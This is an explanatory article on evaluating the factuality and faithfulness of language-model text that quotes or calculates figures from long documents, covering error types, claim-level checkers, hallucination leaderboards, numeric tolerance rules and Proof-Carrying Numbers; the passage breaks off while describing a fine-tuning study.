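# Evaluating the factuality and faithfulness of generated text that contains numbers or draws on long documents

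## What counts as an error, and how generated text is checked

Language models summarize annual reports and court decisions, and answer questions using scientific papers and tables. Evaluating such text means checking whether its statements are true and whether the source document supports them. The generator is the model that writes the text, and the source is the document it works from. The checker is the program, person or other model that judges whether a statement is true or supported.

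A wrong figure looks just like a right one, so a reader can't detect it from the prose alone. The annual report of Harrow Foods, an invented company, gives revenue of $412.6 million for 2024 and $380.2 million for 2023. A correct sentence about it is "Revenue rose 8.5% to $412.6 million in 2024." The $412.6 million is a quoted figure, copied from the report, and the 8.5% is a derived figure, which the generator had to calculate. A generator can get this sentence wrong in at least five ways.

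| Error | Generated sentence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digit | Revenue rose 8.5% to $421.6 million in 2024. | Two digits changed places. |
| Wrong scale | Revenue rose 8.5% to $412.6 billion in 2024. | The digits are right and the amount is a thousand times too large. |
| Wrong year | Revenue was $380.2 million in 2024. | The figure belongs to 2023. |
| Wrong calculation | Revenue rose 7.9% to $412.6 million in 2024. | The generator divided the increase by 2024 revenue instead of 2023 revenue. |
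| Figure found nowhere | Revenue rose 8.5% to $412.6 million in 2024, from 1,900 shops. | The annual report contains no number of shops. |

Altered digits, the error most people would look for first, seem to be rare. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about US company filings to three AI agents and checked each figure in the answers twice. The first check was whether the figure's digits and arithmetic matched the filing. The second was whether the figure belonged to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the answer gave it. In every type of filing, at least 91.6% of each agent's figures passed the first check. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims were figures that passed the first check but failed the second, which they call "right number, wrong account". For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column printed in dollars as thousands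 and turned $542 into $0.54 million. The scoring rules also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as this kind of error. Without those cases, the share is 54% to 72%.

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 190 wrong answers by financial agents. In 145 of them the evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported, and in 32 the agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Only two were arithmetic or sign errors. A single language-model call classified the errors and no person validated the results, so the proportions are rough. In one example, an agent was asked how significant one Caterpillar segment was. It correctly divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's to get 19.1%, but it should have used a different denominator, which it had also retrieved and which gives 17.5%.

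### True, supported, or neither

In February 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft mistakenly forecast that a profit margin would grow by about 500 basis points, or five percentage points. Its corrected release changed the figure to 50 basis points (Lyft, 2024). According to CBS News' *Typo in Lyft earnings sends shares aloft nearly 70%*, the shares rose by as much as 67% before the company corrected the figure less than an hour later.

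A statement is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, and faithful if the source supports it, whether or not the source is right. A summary of Lyft's first version that gave the figure as 500 would have been faithful but false, while one that gave 50 would have been true but unsupported by the source. A checker with access only to the source can measure only faithfulness. Checking factuality requires a second, independent authority, and in Lyft's case none existed for most of an hour.

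A hallucination is a generated statement that is unsupported by its source or, where there is no source, by facts about the world. A hallucination can therefore be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Such words appeared in between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four systems, and in 77% of those written by journalists, who add what they know. For the best system, 7.8% of all summaries were unfaithful to the article but factually correct. The systems and their rates are long out of date, but evaluators still disagree about the researchers' view that true additions are acceptable where they make a better summary. That view is harder to defend for a digest of an annual report, because the reader cannot trace the addition to any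 source.

Papers define "hallucination" differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but not hallucinating. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but still a hallucination, because it conflicts with the input. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) uses "factual hallucination" for any statement that contradicts established facts, which would include the Tokyo answer. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because they use different definitions.

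An unfaithful statement may contradict its source or merely lack support in it. The $421.6 million contradicts the Harrow Foods report, which gives a different figure for the same quantity, while the report neither supports nor contradicts the 1,900 shops. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes this distinction by labelling each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The older division by Maynez and colleagues, into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, is similar but depends on where the material came from. They classed a summary's description of Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as intrinsic because it recombined words from the article, although they objected only that the article did not confirm it.

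Guo and colleagues argue for keeping "unverifiable" separate from "supported" because a checker that passes whatever it cannot find counts missing evidence as agreement, and an invented figure is exactly the kind of claim for which evidence is missing. An "unverifiable" verdict is still ambiguous, since the evidence may be absent from the document or the checker may have failed to find it. In a four-week trial of their system with 24 financial analysts, 56% of the 27 hallucinations that slipped through involved calculated figures whose inputs lay outside the passages the system had retrieved. A related error is fabrication, which means giving a specific answer to a question that the source does not answer. An example is replying with a number when someone asks how many shops Harrow Foods runs and the source does not say.

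### From text to verdicts

Most checkers split the text into claims, look for evidence on each claim, judge the claim against what they find, and combine the verdicts into a result for the whole text. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. In a long document, looking for the evidence is a task of its own, called retrieval. The Harrow Foods sentence contains three claims: that revenue in 2024 was $412.6 million, that it rose, and that the rise was 8.5%. If only the percentage were wrong, the first two claims would still be true.

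The splitting step owes its present form largely to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT packed 4.4 facts into an average sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so one verdict per sentence would have thrown away much of the information. For a response *y* with the set of facts *A* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

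$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Each fact scores 1 if it is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

The score excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and including those in the denominator lowers its share of supported facts to 50.0%. The score also does not measure omissions. One biography of Mary I of England was accurate throughout but never explained how she came to be queen. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of refusals and the number of facts per response alongside the score.

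Their method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet them reasonably well. Company reports fit the last two less well, because a wrong revenue figure does more damage than a wrong founding year, and because companies restate earlier figures. Guo and colleagues handle restatements by using the most recent filing and flagging the conflict, but this is a convention, and a different one would change some verdicts.

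### The families of checker

**Word overlap.** The standard automatic measure for summaries has long been *ROUGE* (2004), which counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with summaries written by people. It does not compare the summary with the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but leaves almost every word in place. Altering the digit in the Harrow Foods sentence changes one word in eight. In the data of Maynez and colleagues, ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

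**Question answering.** Wang and colleagues proposed a different test, in which one model writes questions about the summary and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score measures how well the answers match. On one set of news summaries, the score's correlation with human judgement was 0.55, against 0.18 for a common version of ROUGE, but on a set with freer wording it was only 0.17. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) published a similar method in *FEQA* within weeks. Maynez and colleagues tried their own version and found almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.04). One reason is that the question itself can contain the summary's error. A garbled summary about a coal mine led to the question "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the answer from the source was "coal". The test is also weak on figures, because Wang and colleagues compare answers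 by shared words, so "412.6 million" and "412.6 billion" would get half credit.

**Entailment models.** An entailment model is a smaller model trained to classify whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Here the first passage is the source and the second is the claim. Maynez and colleagues got a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness this way, the best of the measures they tried, though they noted that a summary can score well by copying the source's first sentence. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had already trained a checker specifically for summaries, using source sentences that they altered by rule. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed earlier poor results to researchers applying models trained on pairs of sentences to whole documents. Comparing sentence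 with sentence brought balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries) to 74.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Guo and colleagues found that general entailment models still fail on ratios and margins, even when given the right passage, because the passage contains the inputs and not the result.

**LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to check generated text. The automatic version of FActScore used one in 2023, giving a model passages retrieved from Wikipedia and a single fact, then asking "True or False?" *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) lists such scoring, along with question answering and entailment, as one of the main ways to test a summary without a human-written reference. A judge needs no special training and can follow written instructions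 about what to count as an error. But it can also hallucinate, as Cherif notes, and its reliability has to be measured.

**Executable code.** The direct way to check a derived figure is to recalculate it. Guo and colleagues match each such claim to one of 47 financial formulas, fetch the inputs from table cells and accept differences of up to 0.5%. Code checks the arithmetic but not the choice of inputs, so it can calculate a growth rate from the wrong year's revenue without raising an error. *VeriFin* (2026), which tests answers with formulas and a logic solver, rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because the system had compared it with figures for 2026. In Guan and colleagues' method, a language model proposes the inputs and a supporting quotation for each, then ordinary code discards any quotation that does not occur in the evidence and applies the rules. This guards against invented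 quotations, but the model can still assign the wrong period or unit.

### Counting the checker's own mistakes

Every checker makes mistakes, so its results are hard to interpret without its error rates. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, 50 of which a careful reader has found to be wrong.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Checker passes it | 10 | 912 | 922 |
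| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a checker flags 78 claims, including 40 of the errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Even with this low false positive rate, nearly half the flags are false alarms, because the text has far more correct claims than errors. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would give 160 true flags and 32 false ones. Precision would rise to 83% without any improvement in the checker.

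A checker's average recall can hide weaker detection of small numerical errors, the cases that matter most for figures. On 1,200 financial answers, Guo and colleagues' checker reached 90.2% recall and 92.7% precision, but its recall dropped to 71.4% for wrong values within 5% of the right one.

Some authors also use "precision" to mean the share of accepted claims that are correct. By this measure, Guan and colleagues report 76.7% for their system on one benchmark, against 56.4% for an LLM judge. The checker in the table would score 99%, because 912 of the 922 claims it passed were correct, even though half of its flags are false alarms.

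## What short general-domain tests leave out

Anyone choosing a model to write about annual reports will probably start with a public leaderboard. Three well-known ones are Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Google's FACTS Grounding, and AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each summarizes a model's reliability in one or two headline scores, and none is designed to test whether a model can calculate a figure from a long document. The table gives source lengths in tokens, the units in which models read text, each about three quarters of an English word.

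| Test | Task | Length of source | What gets a verdict | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old set | Summarize 1,000 articles | Short | The whole summary | Long documents |
| Vectara, new set | Summarize over 7,700 articles | Up to 32,000 tokens | The whole summary | Calculation, type of error |
| FACTS Grounding | Answer 1,719 requests about documents | Up to 32,000 tokens, 2,500 on average | The whole response | Mathematics, complex reasoning |
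| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 questions | No source | A short answer | Faithfulness to a source |

### Vectara's old and new articles

Vectara sells software that generates answers from a customer's documents, and it has run its leaderboard since 2023. It gives a model an article to summarize, then runs the summary through its own checker, HHEM, which returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries. Refusals do not count towards the rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized. The company's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) put the number of ranked models at over 160. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents that a search has found.)

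The leading models eventually scored too close together for the old set to separate them, partly because it had only 1,000 articles. At that size, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a model at 1.5% may be no better than one at 2%. With 7,700 articles, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points.

Vectara introduced the larger set in late 2025. It covers ten fields, including medicine, law and finance. The company classed 3,792 articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a first-person news article about panic attacks, and its complex example is a passage from a chip manual that explains which pins determine how a device starts up and repeatedly refers to tables elsewhere in the manual.

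Rates on the new set were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest, had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results show that a buyer who chose by general ability would have picked one of the less faithful summarizers.

Vectara also found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and when it sorted the articles into ten length bands, rates generally rose with length. The bands are better evidence about length than the gap between the old and new sets, because Vectara changed both the articles and the prompt between those sets. The rise across bands could also have other explanations, such as longer summaries. Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so a 32,000-token article allows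 a summary of up to 4,800 words, which has many more chances to contain an error than a short one.

The checker could also produce part of the trend if it becomes less reliable as articles get longer. Suppose a generator writes unfaithful summaries for 3% of articles at any length, and the checker catches 90% of them. If the checker also wrongly flags 2% of the good summaries of short articles and 8% of the good summaries of long ones, the measured rate will be 4.6% for short articles and 10.5% for long ones. The rate more than doubles although the generator has not changed. If the checker instead misses more errors in summaries of long articles, the true rise is steeper than the measured one. Human labels for summaries of both short and long articles would show whether the checker's reliability changes with length, but the labels in the FaithBench data set cover summaries from the old leaderboard.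 Controlled experiments, which vary the length and hold the task fixed, avoid some of these problems.

Vectara has a commercial interest here too. It sells HHEM, which does the scoring, and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. The articles are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. These are reasons to look for confirmation elsewhere, though they don't make the ranking wrong.

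Vectara breaks down its hallucination rates by field, complexity and length, but not by type of error. A summary that turns $412.6 million into $412.6 billion counts the same as one that adds a harmless unsupported adjective. Even with a perfectly accurate checker, the rates would not show how often summaries get figures wrong.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 human-written requests, each about a document from the web. The model has to answer at length using only that document. The tasks include finding facts, comparing information and rewriting, as well as summarizing, and the documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law.

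The test allows documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but the average is 2,500 tokens, or about 1,900 words, which is closer to the length of a magazine article than an annual report. The five examples in the paper run from about 900 to 2,100 tokens. One pairs a list of money-saving tips for students with the request "What are some tips on saving money?"

It also doesn't test numerical reasoning, by design. Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid requests that called for mathematical or logical reasoning or expert knowledge, then checked every example by hand to make sure none required mathematical knowledge or complex reasoning. A model might have to explain why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, but it should never have to calculate the percentage. Answers can still quote figures, but derived figures should be rare.

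Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) originally scored the responses. A response counts as accurate only if the judge finds every claim in it supported, and the score is the average over the three judges. To keep models from scoring well with vague answers, responses that the judges find don't address the request also count as inaccurate. At launch the best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

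This standard is strict, since one wrong digit should fail the whole response, but the judges often missed errors. Jacovi and colleagues compared them with human verdicts on about 400 responses. With the best prompt for each, the judges caught only 44% to 68% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 5% to 17% of the faithful ones. Using several judges limits the advantage a model gets from judging its own work, which averaged about three percentage points. It does not recover the missed errors, because the final score averages the judges' percentages instead of combining the errors each one found.

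### The four-part FACTS Leaderboard

In December 2025 the same group published *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which combines FACTS Grounding with three other tests. Parametric has 2,104 factual questions that a model must answer from memory, Search has 1,884 that it answers with a web search tool, and Multimodal has roughly 1,500 about images. The overall score is the average of the four, which can hide large differences between them.

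| Model | Overall | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9% | 58.3% | 16.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first overall because of its high scores on Parametric and Search. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by five points on Grounding, the part closest to summarizing a report. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked below o3 overall but scored almost twice as high on Grounding. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the Grounding and Parametric rankings is only 0.28. Fifteen models are too few for a precise estimate, but knowing facts and sticking to a document are clearly different skills.

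The suite contains some numerical work. One Search question requires adding three boxers' birth years, and Multimodal includes charts and graphs. But Grounding, the part with documents, kept its original requests, which avoid mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite the analysis of financial reports as an example of work that needs both faithfulness to a document and general knowledge. No part of the suite tests that combination together with calculation.

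The second version of Grounding kept the same requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On a new set of 320 responses with human verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of 68 unfaithful responses and GPT-5 caught 46, as calculated from the published precision and recall. More than half of the responses each judge flagged were faithful. The top score fell from 83.6% in the first version to 74.2% in the second, although the models were newer. The new judges are probably part of the reason, so scores from the two versions should not be compared.

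### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests memory, so it has no source document. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 short questions on 42 topics without documents or tools, and told them to answer only if they were confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, the two main measures are:

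$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A combined index subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and divides by the number of questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of 36 models at launch.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. These figures imply that, among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's and about 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined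 to answer much more often.

Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and leaving 3,000. In that autumn's results, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

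Jackson and colleagues' test does not show that Gemini 4 Argon writes the most faithful summaries. They revised or removed questions that depended on one particular source, except in fields such as law, where the exact text matters. The test therefore leaves out most of what an evaluator of summaries needs to know.

The errors also arise differently. A model without a source can avoid a wrong answer by declining. When a model summarizes the Harrow Foods report, the revenue figure is in its input, and the model goes wrong by taking it from the wrong row or assigning it to the wrong year. Declining when unsure does little to prevent these errors, because no information appears to be missing.

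The FACTS results offer a rough test of this. On Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each declined 1.9% of the questions, and both would have a hallucination rate of about 95% by the AA-Omniscience formula. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on Grounding, while o3 scored 36.2%. Two models that guess equally often can therefore differ widely in how well they follow a document, although this is only one pair of models, and the questions and instructions differ from those of AA-Omniscience.

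### Why these tests miss wrong figures

In a short text, the evidence for a claim is usually in one place. For example, one FACTS request is to name the famous economists mentioned in a 900-token document, and both the generator and the checker can find the answer in a single reading. In an annual report, the revenue figure may be in a table, its unit in a heading, and a correction to it in a footnote 60 pages later. Someone who reads only the table will find the digits but miss the error. Zhu and colleagues' "right number, wrong account" errors are of this kind.

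GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests models on evidence scattered across professional documents. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, and the answers depend on text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Artificial Analysis gives each model the full extracted text of every page, so failures can't come from a search that missed the right page. A response passes only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the time.

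A response can also fail by leaving something out, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The scoring is also strict, because a response must meet every criterion to pass. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks. Still, the test reflects how people use models on reports, where one wrong figure can spoil an otherwise good answer.

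Short tests also contain few figures that need calculation. FACTS Grounding excludes them, and Vectara's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer." A generator that follows this instruction will copy the $412.6 million from the Harrow Foods report and never calculate the 8.5%. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would calculate growth rates, margins or shares. On such a test, a checker can also look better than it is, because it never has to judge a number that does not appear in the source.

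A changed digit barely alters a word-overlap score such as ROUGE, and the effect shrinks as the summary gets longer. One wrong figure in a 200-word summary leaves 99.5% of the words unchanged. The tests in this section use a model as the checker instead of counting shared words, but the model may still miss the digit. HHEM gives a whole summary one score, so a single wrong number matters only if it pushes that score below 0.5. An LLM judge should fail a response for one unsupported claim, yet the FACTS judges passed from a third to half or more of the unfaithful responses, even on texts without difficult numbers. AA-Omniscience is much stricter about digits, as the coal coke question shows, which is possible because each answer is a single short item with a known correct value.

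If a document is about a well-known subject, a model may also answer correctly from memory without using the document, and a checker that finds the same fact in the source will count the answer as faithful. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that their documents come from the web and may be in the models' training data. They argue that the requests are new, that pretraining does not optimize what the score measures, and that the comparison is fair because all leading models were trained on large amounts of web text.

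The argument about fairness is the weakest of the three. It concerns the ranking of models, but someone who wants an error rate for unfamiliar documents needs the scores themselves to hold for those documents. If every model gets some help from memory, every score is too high. The help may also be unequal, since accuracy on Parametric ranged from 16% to 76% among models that had all learned from the web. Memory doesn't help with an annual report published last week, because the figures are new. The model remembers last year's revenue, which would be an error in the summary.

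## Checking figures and calculations

Suppose an annual report lists revenue of $4.21 billion for 2023 and $4.58 billion for 2024, and a generated summary reads "Revenue grew 8.8% to $4.6 billion." Both figures are correct, although neither appears in the report. A checker that searches the report for "8.8" or "4.6" will find nothing, and one that recalculates the growth from the wrong inputs will wrongly flag the 8.8% as an error.

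### The procedure for one claim

1. Extract the number with its unit, scale, period and entity, and note which quantity it measures. For "$4.6 billion" these are dollars, billions, 2024, the company and revenue.
2. Decide whether the figure is quoted or derived. The $4.6 billion is a quoted figure, because it is the report's $4.58 billion to one decimal place. The 8.8% is derived.
3. Find the source figures, matching them on entity, quantity and period as well as on digits. The $4.6 billion needs one source figure and the growth rate needs two. If they are in a table, finding the right cell is a task of its own.
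4. Recalculate a derived figure in code, using the most precise inputs that the source gives. Here, the increase of 0.37 divided by 4.21 is 8.8%.
5. Compare the result with the text, within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The false alarm comes from the fourth step. A checker that takes the $4.6 billion from the summary and rounds the earlier figure to $4.2 billion will calculate growth of 9.5% and reject a correct claim. To avoid this, the checker should use the figures in the source and round only at the end.

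An LLM often extracts the numbers to be checked, and if it misreads one, the checker judges a claim that the text never made. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. The benchmark asks models to predict values from past records, such as a 51-year-old man's likely insurance bill. A judge model extracts the predicted values from each answer, along with the wording that supports them. The pipeline then looks for that wording in the original answer, using approximate text matching and an entailment model, so that a value the judge invented does not count.

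Approximate matching is risky for digits, because "$4.58 billion" and "$4.85 billion" differ in only two of their 13 characters. A checker can match the surrounding words loosely, but it should match the digits exactly. It also needs to confirm that it has the right value, since an answer comparing two people's predicted bills contains two amounts.

### How much difference to allow

Reports round their figures before printing them. A printed $4.21 billion stands for anything from $4.205 billion to $4.215 billion, and $4.58 billion for anything from $4.575 billion to $4.585 billion. Growth is lowest if revenue started at the top of its range and ended at the bottom, and highest in the opposite case:

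$$\frac{4.575}{4.215}-1\approx 8.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{4.585}{4.205}-1\approx 9.0\%$$

The company's unrounded accounts could therefore show any growth from about 8.5% to 9.0%, and the company may use those accounts to calculate the growth rate it prints. If the report gives 8.6%, a summary that repeats 8.6% is faithful, even though recalculating from the printed figures gives 8.8%. If the report gives no growth rate, a generator that writes 8.6% has miscalculated, although the 8.6% might be true, because it had only the printed figures to work with.

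A practical rule is to look for a printed rate first. If there is none, the checker recalculates the rate, and the figure in the text must match the result to the number of decimals the text gives. The checker can send other values between 8.5% and 9.0% to a person and flag everything outside that range.

A looser tolerance would also have prevented the false alarm, but it would let real errors through. For example, a generator that divides the increase by 2024 revenue instead of 2023 revenue gets 8.1%. A checker with a tolerance of one percentage point would accept that figure even if it had calculated the correct 8.8%.

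Rounding has a much larger effect on small figures. If profit rose from $0.02 billion to $0.03 billion, the rounded figures give growth of 50%, but the unrounded growth could be anything from 0% to 133%. A single fixed tolerance can't suit both this case and the revenue figures, so the checker should calculate the range from the number of digits in the source.

The tolerance also needs a unit. Guo and colleagues allow a 0.5% difference when their FinGround system recalculates a figure, which could mean 0.5% of the result or half a percentage point. In the example, 0.5% of the result allows growth of roughly 8.75% to 8.83%, which would reject a correctly copied 8.6% if the system treated it as a calculation. Half a percentage point allows roughly 8.3% to 9.3%.

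### Percentage points and scale

Some errors keep the digits and change only the unit or scale. If a profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) rises from 10% to 12%, a summary might say it rose by 2% instead of 2 percentage points. If a revenue table headed "in millions of dollars" contains the entry 4,580, a summary might report $4,580 instead of $4,580 million.

| Generated text | Verdict | Reason |
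|---|---|---|
| The margin rose by 2 percentage points. | Right | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| The margin rose by 20%. | Right, but easy to misread | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| The margin rose by 2%. | Wrong | A 2% rise would bring it to 10.2%. |
| Revenue was $4.58 billion. | Right | 4,580 million = 4.58 billion |
| Revenue was $4.58 million. | Wrong | The amount is a thousand times too small. |
| Revenue was $4,580. | Wrong | The text lost the heading's "millions". |

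To handle these cases, code should convert every amount to a single unit, such as dollars, before comparing. It should store "percent" and "percentage points" as different units, so that a change of 2% never matches a change of two points. The scale often appears in a heading or note far from the number, so the extraction step has to record it with the number. A checker that compares only digits would pass the last row of the table.

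### A separate check for each type of claim

Before checking claims, FinGround sorts them into six types: numerical, temporal, entity-attribute (a property of a company, for example), comparative, regulatory and computational. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for an exact match in the table cells. It recalculates computational claims and uses a trained classifier to check the rest.

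Guo and colleagues tested the effect of sorting claims by removing that step and comparing the final answers, after the system had rewritten the claims it rejected. Without sorting, the share of hallucinated claims rose from 3.6% to 7.2% on FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports, and from 4.9% to 11.7% on FinanceBench, which uses regulatory filings. Computational claims had the highest hallucination rate of any type, 28.4%, although code can check them more directly than most other claims.

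Cautious wording caused 52% of the system's false alarms. For example, a summary that gives revenue as "approximately $4.6 billion" is correct but fails a strict comparison with $4.58 billion. Another 31% of the false alarms involved figures that a company had later restated. Checking systems therefore need explicit rules about which differences to accept and which version of a restated figure to use. Automatic correction can also introduce errors. Guo and colleagues found a new error in 4.1% of the rewritten claims they evaluated.

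An answer can contain only supported figures and still not answer the question. On FinQA, removing unsupported claims reduced hallucinations much more than it improved accuracy. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had a hallucination rate of 18.6% and answered 73.4% of questions correctly. FinGround cut the hallucination rate to 3.6% but raised accuracy only to 75.1%.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes checking each number when it is displayed, whereas FinGround checks a finished answer. The method suits applications that draw on a statistical database. Each entry the application retrieves becomes a structured claim with an identifier, a quantity, an entity, a date, a value and a unit. One such claim is that GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.7%.

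The language model must write each number inside a tag that names the claim it comes from. The software that displays the answer then compares each tagged number with its claim. It labels the number "verified" and adds a visible mark if the two match, and labels it "flagged" if they don't. A number without a tag is "bare" and is still displayed, but without the mark.

The application chooses which kinds of match to accept:

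- exact equality, which might suit a drug dose
- equality after rounding to a stated number of decimals
- equality after a change of scale, such as "K" for thousands
- a value within a set distance of the original, if the text includes a word such as "about"

For the last kind, let *v* be the displayed value and *v\** the value in the claim. The application sets a fixed margin δ and a relative margin ρ, and the larger of the two applies:

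$$|v-v^*|\le\max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

This rule would deal with many of FinGround's false alarms over cautious wording.

Solatorio proves that a number can get the verification mark only if it matches a claim under the chosen rules, and that making the rules stricter never lets additional numbers pass. The display software assigns the mark, so a model cannot produce it by writing "verified" or printing a tick.

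However, the guarantee is only as good as the rules. The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, a displayed 6% correctly matches a source figure of 5.7%, but a displayed 6.4% also matches, because 5.7 and 6.4 both round to 6. Rounding only the source figure, to the number of decimals in the text, is safer. The scale rule, as written, accepts a match if any permitted multiplier makes the numbers equal. An implementation should also require the matching scale word in the text, or it may accept an amount that is a thousand times too small.

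The check also doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. If a model writes that inflation in the Philippines was 5.7% and tags the number with the GDP claim, the number will match and get the mark. This is the "right number, wrong account" error that Zhu and colleagues described. Solatorio acknowledges that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole statement.

Coverage is another limit, since the model may output numbers without tags. The application would also have to calculate derived figures, such as the 8.8%, and add them to the set of claims before the model could cite them.

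### What pattern matching catches and misses

The easiest check is to use a search pattern to find amounts in the text, then look for them in the source. Li and Liu (2026) used such patterns in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* to study fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialized examples. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and another on the same kind of material plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

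Each model summarized 240 passages, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half the passages contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries was invented. Li and Liu sorted fabrications into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Two people also labelled a sample of 200 outputs, which gives the error rates of the patterns.

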